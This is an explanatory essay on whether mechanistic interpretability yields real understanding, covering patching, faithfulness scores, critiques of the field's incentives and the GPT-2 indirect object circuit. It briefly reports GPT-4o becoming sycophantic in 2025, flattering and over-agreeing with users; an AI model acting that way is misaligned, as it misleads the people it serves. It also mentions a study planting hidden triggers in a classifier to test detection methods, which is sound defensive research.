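# Does interpretability research progress in understanding or in publishable artifacts?

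## What a circuit claim says and how it is tested

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data, so nobody designs the steps it uses to compute them. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that has drawn most of the recent argument, tries to recover those steps by looking inside the network, as an engineer might work out what a program does from its machine code. Some researchers do this out of scientific interest, while others hope to catch a model whose answers hide what it is computing.

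Interpretability research has produced many named components, scores and diagrams of internal mechanisms. Critics suspect that the field rewards convincing papers whether or not their explanations are right. To judge that complaint, we need to know what researchers typically claim and what evidence supports it. A typical claim is about a circuit, a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one particular behaviour.

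### Inside a language model

Most of the disputed claims are about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads, often a dozen or more side by side, copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token position separately; its individual units are the neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the arrangement as a running sum:

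$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $i$, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, and $r^{(i)}$ is the total so far, called the residual stream. Every component takes this total as input and adds its own output back. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one score, a logit, for each possible next token, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

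An activation is a number that a component outputs while the model processes an input. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next. Because they are stored in the computer's memory, a researcher can record any activation, overwrite it, and let the rest of the computation continue. Nearly all the evidence for circuits comes from doing this.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge is a route by which one component's output reaches another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also requires the subgraph to be sparse and to recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. It acknowledges that this definition depends on method,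 so drawing the graph or measuring success differently produces a different circuit.

### From a behaviour to a diagram

In subject-verb agreement, a standard test case, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Researchers first need to measure this preference, usually with the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this metric the most, though they warn that it can rise simply because an intervention has lowered the wrong answer's logit. Probabilities are more misleading, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

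The experiment next needs pairs of prompts, such as "The parents" (the clean prompt) and "The parent" (the corrupted one). These differ only in grammatical number, so any difference in the output must come from number. The choice of pair therefore determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them will find components that distinguish the two politicians. It will miss any component that represents the fact that the answer should be a country, because that component behaves the same way in both prompts.

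The central experiment is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs of the model. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its saved clean value. Writing LD for the logit difference, the patching score is

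$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. For example, if the clean run gives 3.0, the corrupted run −3.0 and the patched run 0.0, the score is 3.0/6.0, or 0.5. The researcher repeats this for every head and plots the results.

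Patching can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse (noising) tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who runs only one direction can miss part of the circuit. Suppose a component C responds only when A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A or B, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A alone does not break it because B is still intact.

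Ablation, a blunter method than patching, removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero (zero ablation) or to their average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching, partly because ablation is more likely to push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Choices of method can change the finding. When Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt with random noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping in a different landmark did.

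The researcher keeps the components with large effects, discards the rest, and then works out what each remaining one does. A head that always attends to the preceding token, for example, is labeled a "previous token head". This step depends on someone's reading of the patterns, and it can easily be skipped. Bayat Makou and colleagues' outline of the manual process includes interpreting each component's role as a separate stage before the final evaluation. Their outline of automated discovery goes straight from scoring edges to selecting a subgraph and evaluating it, so it can produce a circuit that scores well without any explanation of what its parts do.

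### The faithfulness score

To check a finished circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Let $m$ be the average value of the chosen metric, $C$ the circuit running alone, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues then define faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

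Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.0 and the circuit alone 2.6. Faithfulness is then 2.6/3.0, or about 87%. This means that the circuit's average preference for the right verb is 87% as strong as the full model's. It does not mean that the circuit picks the right verb 87% of the time, or that anyone has explained 87% of the computation. The score also depends on the fully ablated model. If that model had kept a difference of 1.0, perhaps because "are" is the more likely word whatever the subject, the same circuit output would score 1.6/2.0, or 80%.

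The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for a circuit handling one kind of misleading sentence and 3.48 for another, which means the second circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that push against the correct answer. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these scores because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues, they change with the ablation method.

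Faithfulness also does not measure what happens when the circuit is removed. Arora and colleagues therefore add a completeness score, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If the model in the example still reached 1.5 without its circuit, completeness would be 0.5, meaning the rest of the model could do half the job even though the circuit can do most of it alone. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a further condition, minimality, which requires that removing any single member make the circuit a worse match for the model. Many papers do not claim minimality. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the typical test is only whether a set of components is sufficient, not whether it is the smallest such set.

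### Three claims in one sentence

A circuit paper might report, to take an invented example, that "Head 5 in layer 8 detects plural subjects, and together with four other heads it explains how the model does agreement." This means that the head matters to agreement, that its role is to detect plural subjects, and that the five heads together account for the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates the inference from causal relevance to causal role from the inference from components' roles to their organisation. A paper can publish the whole claim even if it has made only the first inference.

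Patching and ablation are the right evidence that a component matters, but their results can mislead. Some heads are backups, which do little until another head fails. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small. When each group of heads was corrupted on its own, the backups scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14, because the backups had compensated for the missing primaries. With downstream components held at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A head can also matter for the target task only because it matters for every task. The paper therefore subtracts the average damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks from the damage it does to the target task.

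None of this shows what the component does. Knowing that it is head 5 in layer 8, for example, does not tell us that its role is to detect plurals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls localisation a useful starting point but says it "does not reveal how the relevant information is computed or represented". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how much evidence there can be about a component without establishing its role.

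Quirke picked out five heads in a Qwen model that seemed responsible for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5, while the largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486. Simple classifiers could identify the type of task from the activations of heads selected this way. Restoring the leading head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Many papers would have named the head at this point, but Quirke went on to copy its activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt to test whether this would push the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but the equivalent rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts called for the same operation. The head was carrying general context from one prompt to the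 other, and there was no sign of a separable instruction to add.

The full version of this test covered only about 8 of 15 model-task combinations. Quirke's method did recover some known transferable states elsewhere, but he grants that it might miss a state of a different kind. The case still shows that a role needs its own test, and its name is a hypothesis until it passes one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists mistaking hypotheses for conclusions as one of the field's recurring failures.

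Another difficulty with claiming that a whole circuit explains a behaviour is that other circuits may do equally well, which researchers call a problem of identifiability. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, as they would if the model had specialised, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In every model above the smallest size, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small transformers that used different components for two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. Two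 different diagrams may therefore depict the same computation, and a diagram with a high score may be one of many that would have scored as well.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between the question the evidence addresses and the one the claim implies. In circuit work, the mismatch is usually that the evidence shows that a part matters, while the claim is about how it works.

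### Features, probes and steering

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this noun is plural". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features rather than just one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes superposition as the leading hypothesis for why this happens. On this hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them.

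A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make its replies more formal. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) ranks such methods by the causal support they give. It recommends the mostly correlational methods, which take little compute, for generating hypotheses, and interventions for firmer claims about mechanisms.

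### Understanding and publishable artifacts

"Understanding" is a vague term, so it needs a definition that a result could fail. Here, an explanation counts as understanding if it correctly predicts something new: how the model will respond to inputs that weren't used to build the explanation, what a new intervention will do, or what another model will contain. It must also predict better than a simpler baseline. For agreement, one baseline is the rule "match the verb to the nearest noun", which requires no interpretability and gets "The parents are" right. A circuit explanation can improve on this rule by predicting the model's verb after "The athlete that the managers like", where the nearest noun gives the wrong verb, or by predicting which sentences the model will get wrong after someone removes a particular head. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's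 interpretability team, recommends a related rule called method minimalism, which means trying prompting, probing and other simple methods first and designing something new only once those have failed.

A publishable artifact is a diagram, named component, tool or score that can be a paper's main result whether or not it yields correct predictions. The term is not pejorative, because an artifact can also express real understanding. The dispute is about how often artifacts do.

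Some researchers would object that a definition like this measures science by its applications. David Bau, who leads an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, defended curiosity in a talk responding to Nanda's argument for pragmatic interpretability. In the written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), he recalls that Venetian glassmakers had a thriving trade in spectacles when Galileo ground their glass into a telescope. The telescope's obvious use was spotting distant ships, but Galileo pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing the great question of whether the Earth moves, Bau agreed and revised the story, so he defends curiosity about important questions rather than idle curiosity.

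This is a good argument against demanding that every explanation be useful, but an explanation can make testable predictions before it has a use. Anyone with a telescope could check the predicted positions of Jupiter's moons on the next clear night, long before that knowledge served a purpose. The DeepMind essay and Bau disagree about how to run a research programme. The essay supports curiosity-driven work but recommends a time limit, followed by a proxy task (a measurable task that stands in for the real goal) to confirm that the researchers have found something. Bau would give researchers longer to pursue their questions.

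## The argument that interpretability rewards persuasive stories

Critics who think that interpretability rewards publishable artifacts more than understanding don't accuse anyone of fraud. Their worry is that honest researchers do what gets noticed. No single critic sets out the whole argument, but their points fit together like this:

1. Papers, attention, jobs and funding go to striking findings and new tools.
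2. Reviewers and readers mostly judge the story, because checking the mechanism behind it is expensive.
3. A check that could overturn a finding earns little for whoever runs it.
4. So persuasive accounts pile up faster than anyone tests them.

The conclusion in the last line depends on all three premises. For example, if running checks were well rewarded, people would run them even on stories that had impressed reviewers.

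### Where the rewards go

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a paper can get into a conference on the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the attention mechanistic interpretability gets should depend on its track record, and that it has depended too much on sympathetic grantmakers and the leadership of Anthropic, the AI company behind much of the early work on language model circuits. Neither paper supports its complaint with data on hiring or grants.

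Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing. The count rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than in any other track they compared. A random interpretability paper from 2023 also had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. These figures show that interpretability gets attention, but the argument depends on persuasive papers getting more of it than sound ones, which the figures don't measure.

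Early circuit research was also an odd choice for anyone whose main goal was to publish. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models in parallel. One came out of academic language processing and had its own workshop from 2018 and conference track from 2020. The other, which called its work mechanistic interpretability, came from outside language processing. Many of its members were worried about existential risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in the wider AI safety community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Mechanistic work was also hard to publish because it was often qualitative and didn't fit a field that ranks methods by benchmark scores.

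So conference reviewers can't be to blame for habits that the mechanistic community formed before it submitted much work to them, but attention, jobs and grants still could be. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds a good deal of AI safety work, gave out millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Academics who had been doing similar research for years began to call it "mechanistic". "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they write. They also describe a flurry of follow-up papers after Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023. Those researchers may have been chasing a striking result, or sensibly following up a promising method.

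### How a story passes without a test

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability relied too heavily on unverified intuition. They thought pictures made this worse, because a vivid picture makes people feel they understand the network whether or not it is accurate. One of their examples is a neuron that responds to random noise, which looks like television static. A common technique searches for the image that activates a neuron most. For this neuron, it might produce a plain grey square, and anyone who saw only the square would be confidently wrong about what the neuron responds to.

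Experiments on people also support this argument. Saliency maps are a very popular kind of heatmap that marks the parts of an input that supposedly drove a network's decision. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2017 experiment in which these maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. A 2020 experiment found that maps helped only weakly with predictions about new images. However, Leavitt and Morcos are diagnosing habits of reasoning, which can lead researchers to fool themselves with a good picture even without a financial incentive. None of the five impediments they list is about careers.

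Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made similar criticisms of mechanistic work in 2023. Lan and colleagues cite him on cherry-picking, and Orgad and colleagues cite him on weak evaluation. A network has so many neurons and connections that a researcher can choose a few that look interpretable and build a story around them, without correcting for all the candidates that didn't. Casper also objected that researchers tended to invent a new evaluation for each paper, which lets them pick the measure that makes their method look good. He checked all four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, with "interpretability" in the title, and judged that none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. He admitted that a paper of his own had the same fault. Four papers is a tiny sample, though, and an explanation can be true without being useful to an engineer.

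Casper wanted competitive tests that compare methods on the same useful task and can show when they fail. He and his colleagues built one by planting twelve hidden triggers in an image classifier and asking people to identify them using nine interpretability methods. Even with the better methods, people found the right answer less than half the time on average.

The complaint has since appeared in the field's own reviews. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that researchers often show that people can understand a method's output, but pay less attention to whether the output matches the mechanism. They say this "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful". This is the judgment of people who know the literature well, but they don't support it with a count of papers.

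Checking a mechanism takes a lot of effort. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 project at Google DeepMind that applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers needed months of intensive work to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. A conference reviewer with a few weeks and several papers to read can't repeat that work.

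Circuit researchers have a good reply, which is that they intervene on the network instead of just looking at it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) return to Leavitt and Morcos's complaint and conclude that causal and mechanistic work does better because it more often makes claims that an experiment could refute. They still rate those claims as only weakly to moderately falsifiable, and a thought experiment shows why. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. If it detects men, there's no bias. On data like the training set, both labels fit every example, however many interventions the researcher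 runs. Only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which label is right, and a reader who never sees such sentences has little to go on except the story in the paper.

### What a check earns

Lan and colleagues say that when a finding fails the deciding test, many of the results don't fit the requirements for a paper. Replications, negative results and small counterexamples end up in forum posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never see them and the evidence can be lost if a thread is deleted. This is the best support for the claim that researchers get little reward for checking findings, although it shows only where the results go, not what happened to anyone's career.

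Some checks do get published, however. Leavitt and Morcos mention that several studies exposing flaws in saliency methods used their findings to design a better method, which later studies also found flawed. They saw this as healthy iteration. It also suggests that a check is easier to publish when it comes with a new tool. If so, the field rewards checking only in that form.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's own evidence is another problem for the claim. They discuss five lines of work that disappointed: pictures of what neurons respond to, saliency maps, single neurons in the language model BERT, the Chinchilla circuit, and sparse autoencoders. In the last three, the researchers reported the problems with their own work. The BERT team found a compelling pattern and then reported that it vanished on a different dataset. The Chinchilla team reported the trouble with changed formats, and Google DeepMind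 published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders before it moved resources elsewhere. If the field never rewarded self-correction, researchers would have published fewer results like these.

Another group of researchers was more open about failing to fully explain how Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, avoids a forbidden word. Their prompt told the model to answer truthfully in one word but never to say "California", and then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the right answer cut the odds of a correct reply by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they traced this effect to 35 of 1,057 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLP blocks). They set the MLPs aside because there was little earlier work on reverse-engineering them. They then found that even the strongest heads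 used faulty shortcuts that did not reliably suppress the right word. They gave up on a full explanation and wrote in a forum post and a workshop paper that they had mostly failed.

The group still learned something from the project. Some of the heads pushed down whatever word they attended to, forbidden or not, so the group wrote prompts to exploit this. In one, the only forbidden word was "floor", and the model correctly answered "California". When the group described the assistant as "from California", the model answered "Bay". They found similar prompts for the 13-billion-parameter model but not for the 70-billion-parameter one, where they had not looked very hard. Many finished-looking diagrams have never been tested this way, but this partial explanation, which its own discoverers called a failure, led them to new and surprising behaviour.

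One candid team is limited evidence, because nobody can count the failed projects that researchers quietly dropped. A workshop paper is also a modest reward for months of work.

### Whether the stories outrun the tests

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that new findings have "routinely generated short-term excitement" but none has lasted, and that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Segerie, writing from inside the AI safety community, makes a narrower point in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which is that interpretability mostly explains things after someone has found them another way. For example, researchers measured models' performance during training and found that they suddenly acquire the ability to continue a repeated sequence. The attention heads responsible, called induction heads, served to explain this finding. The Llama-2 prompts are a small counterexample,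 since the explanation came before the behaviour.

Potts (2025) gives the most careful defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, taking the skeptics' claims one at a time. He gives counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never improves models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of inspecting image networks to find a classifier that beat the existing ones. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Mosbach and colleagues' data partly support him. Among papers from outside interpretability that drew heavily on the field's ten most cited papers, more than a third proposed new methods. But of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work.

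Potts concedes that he has no interpretability success story to point to in AI safety. His example is from 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through what he calls free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit. This concession seems inconsistent with his earlier defence, which counts free-form analysis of how networks behave as interpretability and credits it with many of AI's advances. By that standard, the GPT-4o repair was a success. If free-form analysis doesn't count, as his concession implies, he would have to give up some of the credit he claims elsewhere. The narrower standard is the useful one here, because no critic doubts that studying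 a model in some way helps.

Neither side has measured whether explanations appear faster than people test them, which is what the argument is about. Doing so would require counting the published explanations and how many of them have had a serious independent check. Mosbach and colleagues come close to counting the explanations, but nobody seems to have counted how many were checked.

There is little direct evidence on incentives. Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language processing. When they asked what interpretability research was missing, 25% of the responses mentioned a unified big picture and 10% the lack of agreement on reliable methods. Respondents who worked in interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than the others did. These answers are opinions about the research, not reports of what got respondents hired. PhD students made up 41.3% of the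 sample and only five respondents were full professors, so few were in a position to hire anyone. The citation data started from two conferences and leave out many of the blogs and machine learning venues where mechanistic work appears. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionability were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer, but this reflects judgments of usefulness rather than incentives.

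Better evidence would come from a study comparing the later jobs and grants of researchers who announced well-known findings with those of researchers who overturned them. The study would also track whether citations to a finding fall after someone refutes it.

### A hard subject and a young field

The main rival explanation is that networks are hard to understand and researchers haven't been trying for long. If so, wrong explanations of networks would be common whatever kind of work the field rewarded.

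Hendrycks and Hiscott make much of the case for this themselves. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. Anything that short has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. If this is right, neat explanations would keep failing even in a field with perfect incentives. The Llama-2 group similarly conjectured that some behaviours may have no explanation simpler than running the model, but noted that larger models seemed harder to trip up, which might mean that they use cleaner mechanisms.

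Potts finds the argument from complexity unconvincing. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists face a harder task without giving up. This is a good reason for optimism, but it also makes difficulty a weaker excuse for not running tests. A biologist can't rerun the same organism a thousand times with one cell changed, but an interpretability researcher can do the equivalent in an afternoon on a small model, so if nobody runs such a test, the complexity of the subject is not the reason.

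The field's youth excuses some people's mistakes more than others'. Lan and colleagues think that mechanistic interpretability benefited from a free-form start, since nobody yet knew what a good experiment looked like, and that it now has enough experience to start setting standards. But Saphra and Wiegreffe show that language researchers had already spent years arguing about correlation and causation, and about missing baselines, before the mechanistic community took up language models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, in which researchers were then losing confidence. Many newcomers learned the subject from guides that began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Some errors that seem due to the field's youth may come from not having read work in neighbouring fields, rather than from incentives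 or the difficulty of the research.

The two main explanations also reinforce each other. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that all of machine learning tends to reward novelty. But in other areas a new method has to improve a score on an established benchmark, and interpretability has no equally clear signal of success. Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of what happens inside a network, so checking a proposed one takes a lot of work, and the more work it takes, the more a good story counts.

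### Four questions for each case

We can still distinguish the two explanations in particular cases, because they lead us to expect different histories. Each of the ten cases below therefore ends with the same questions.

| Question | Answer that favours the incentives explanation | Answer that favours a hard, young subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the researchers claim? | More than their own experiments supported | What the best tests of the time supported |
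| Which check changed the picture? | A simple one that was possible from the start | One that needed new methods or new models |
| Who made the check, and how long did it take? | Outsiders, after years in which others built on the claim | The original team or close colleagues, soon afterwards |
| What survived? | A name or picture that predicts little | A narrower claim that still predicts something |

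The kind of check matters most in judging whether a delay reflects incentives. A three-year delay is hard to explain any other way if the check needed only the original code and an untrained network, but it is not evidence about incentives if the check needed a technique that nobody had invented. Who ran the check is weaker evidence. For example, a rival who overturns a finding within months and gets a well-known paper out of it is an outsider, but the case is evidence against the claim that checks bring little credit.

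These cases are also a selective sample. They are on record because somebody checked the explanation, so they exclude persuasive but wrong explanations that nobody has tested, which are the most numerous if the critics are right. Disputed findings also attract more notice than findings that held up, which makes the field look worse than it is. The cases can help show why explanations failed and how researchers found out, but not what share of all published explanations are wrong.

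## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in any language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain how the model does this. They chose the task because it comes from ordinary language but has a simple solution. They built test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

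Their explanation was that the model follows three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

### Twenty-six heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of these 144 heads to the circuit. They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes to a chosen target, so effects passing through other heads don't count. They first found the heads that directly raise the logit of "Mary", then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the start.

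| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
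| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

Some of these labels have good evidence behind them. To test whether the name movers really copy names, the team passed 1,000 names through the part of each head that determines what it writes. The same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also worked out what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, by replacing their output with output from sentences in which the names had changed identity, position or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

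$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the signal about the position of "John" is correct and −1 if it is reversed. $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. If both signals are reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". So the heads mostly send a pointer to a place in the sentence, and to a lesser extent the name itself. The team fitted the formula to only six measurements, including this one, so it is a summary of them and not a prediction.

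Other labels have weaker support. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They found the backup heads by removing all three name movers, which to their surprise lowered the logit difference by only 5%. They kept the eight largest contributors above a cutoff that they admit was arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers, and one of the others tends to copy "John". The team also did not explain the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task.

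### The original team's own tests

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46.

Their completeness test is stricter than the version described earlier, which removes the whole circuit at once. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compares the logit differences $F$ that remain:

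$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should perform about equally well after the same set of heads $K$ is removed from both, whichever heads are in $K$. The gap was small when the team removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's preference for the right name. These sets mixed heads of several types, and the team usually could not make sense of them. In the minimality test, every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, although for some heads this showed only after the team carefully chose which others to remove first.

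They also compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the larger circuit. It was less complete when they removed random sets or whole types of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly on the worst sets found by a search. A high faithfulness score was therefore poor evidence for the longer list of heads.

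The paper's best test was a prediction that if the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When the team added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, errors fell to 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the increase. The explanation correctly predicted new behaviour, which meets half of the definition of understanding used here. It is less clear that it beat a simpler baseline, because Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

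### One circuit, many scores

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders re-examined the 87% figure in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections between heads but measured its faithfulness by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. Ablating at every word, instead of respecting the positions where each head is supposed to act, lowered the scores. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

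The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. The real circuit's percentages also differed greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

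Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task, so faithfulness scores can depend on the method without being arbitrary. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over sentences containing three different names. This preserves the information that some name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which. Setting activations to zero destroys that information too, so a faithful circuit would also need the parts that make the model output a name at all. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on tiny networks compiled from programs, whose correct circuits are known. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the search and the "correct" answer assumed the same kind of ablation. The 87% is therefore a legitimate score, but it measures something narrower than how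 much of this behaviour we have explained.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the claim that a circuit explains a behaviour into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
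- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random, presumably useless connection that the researchers have added.

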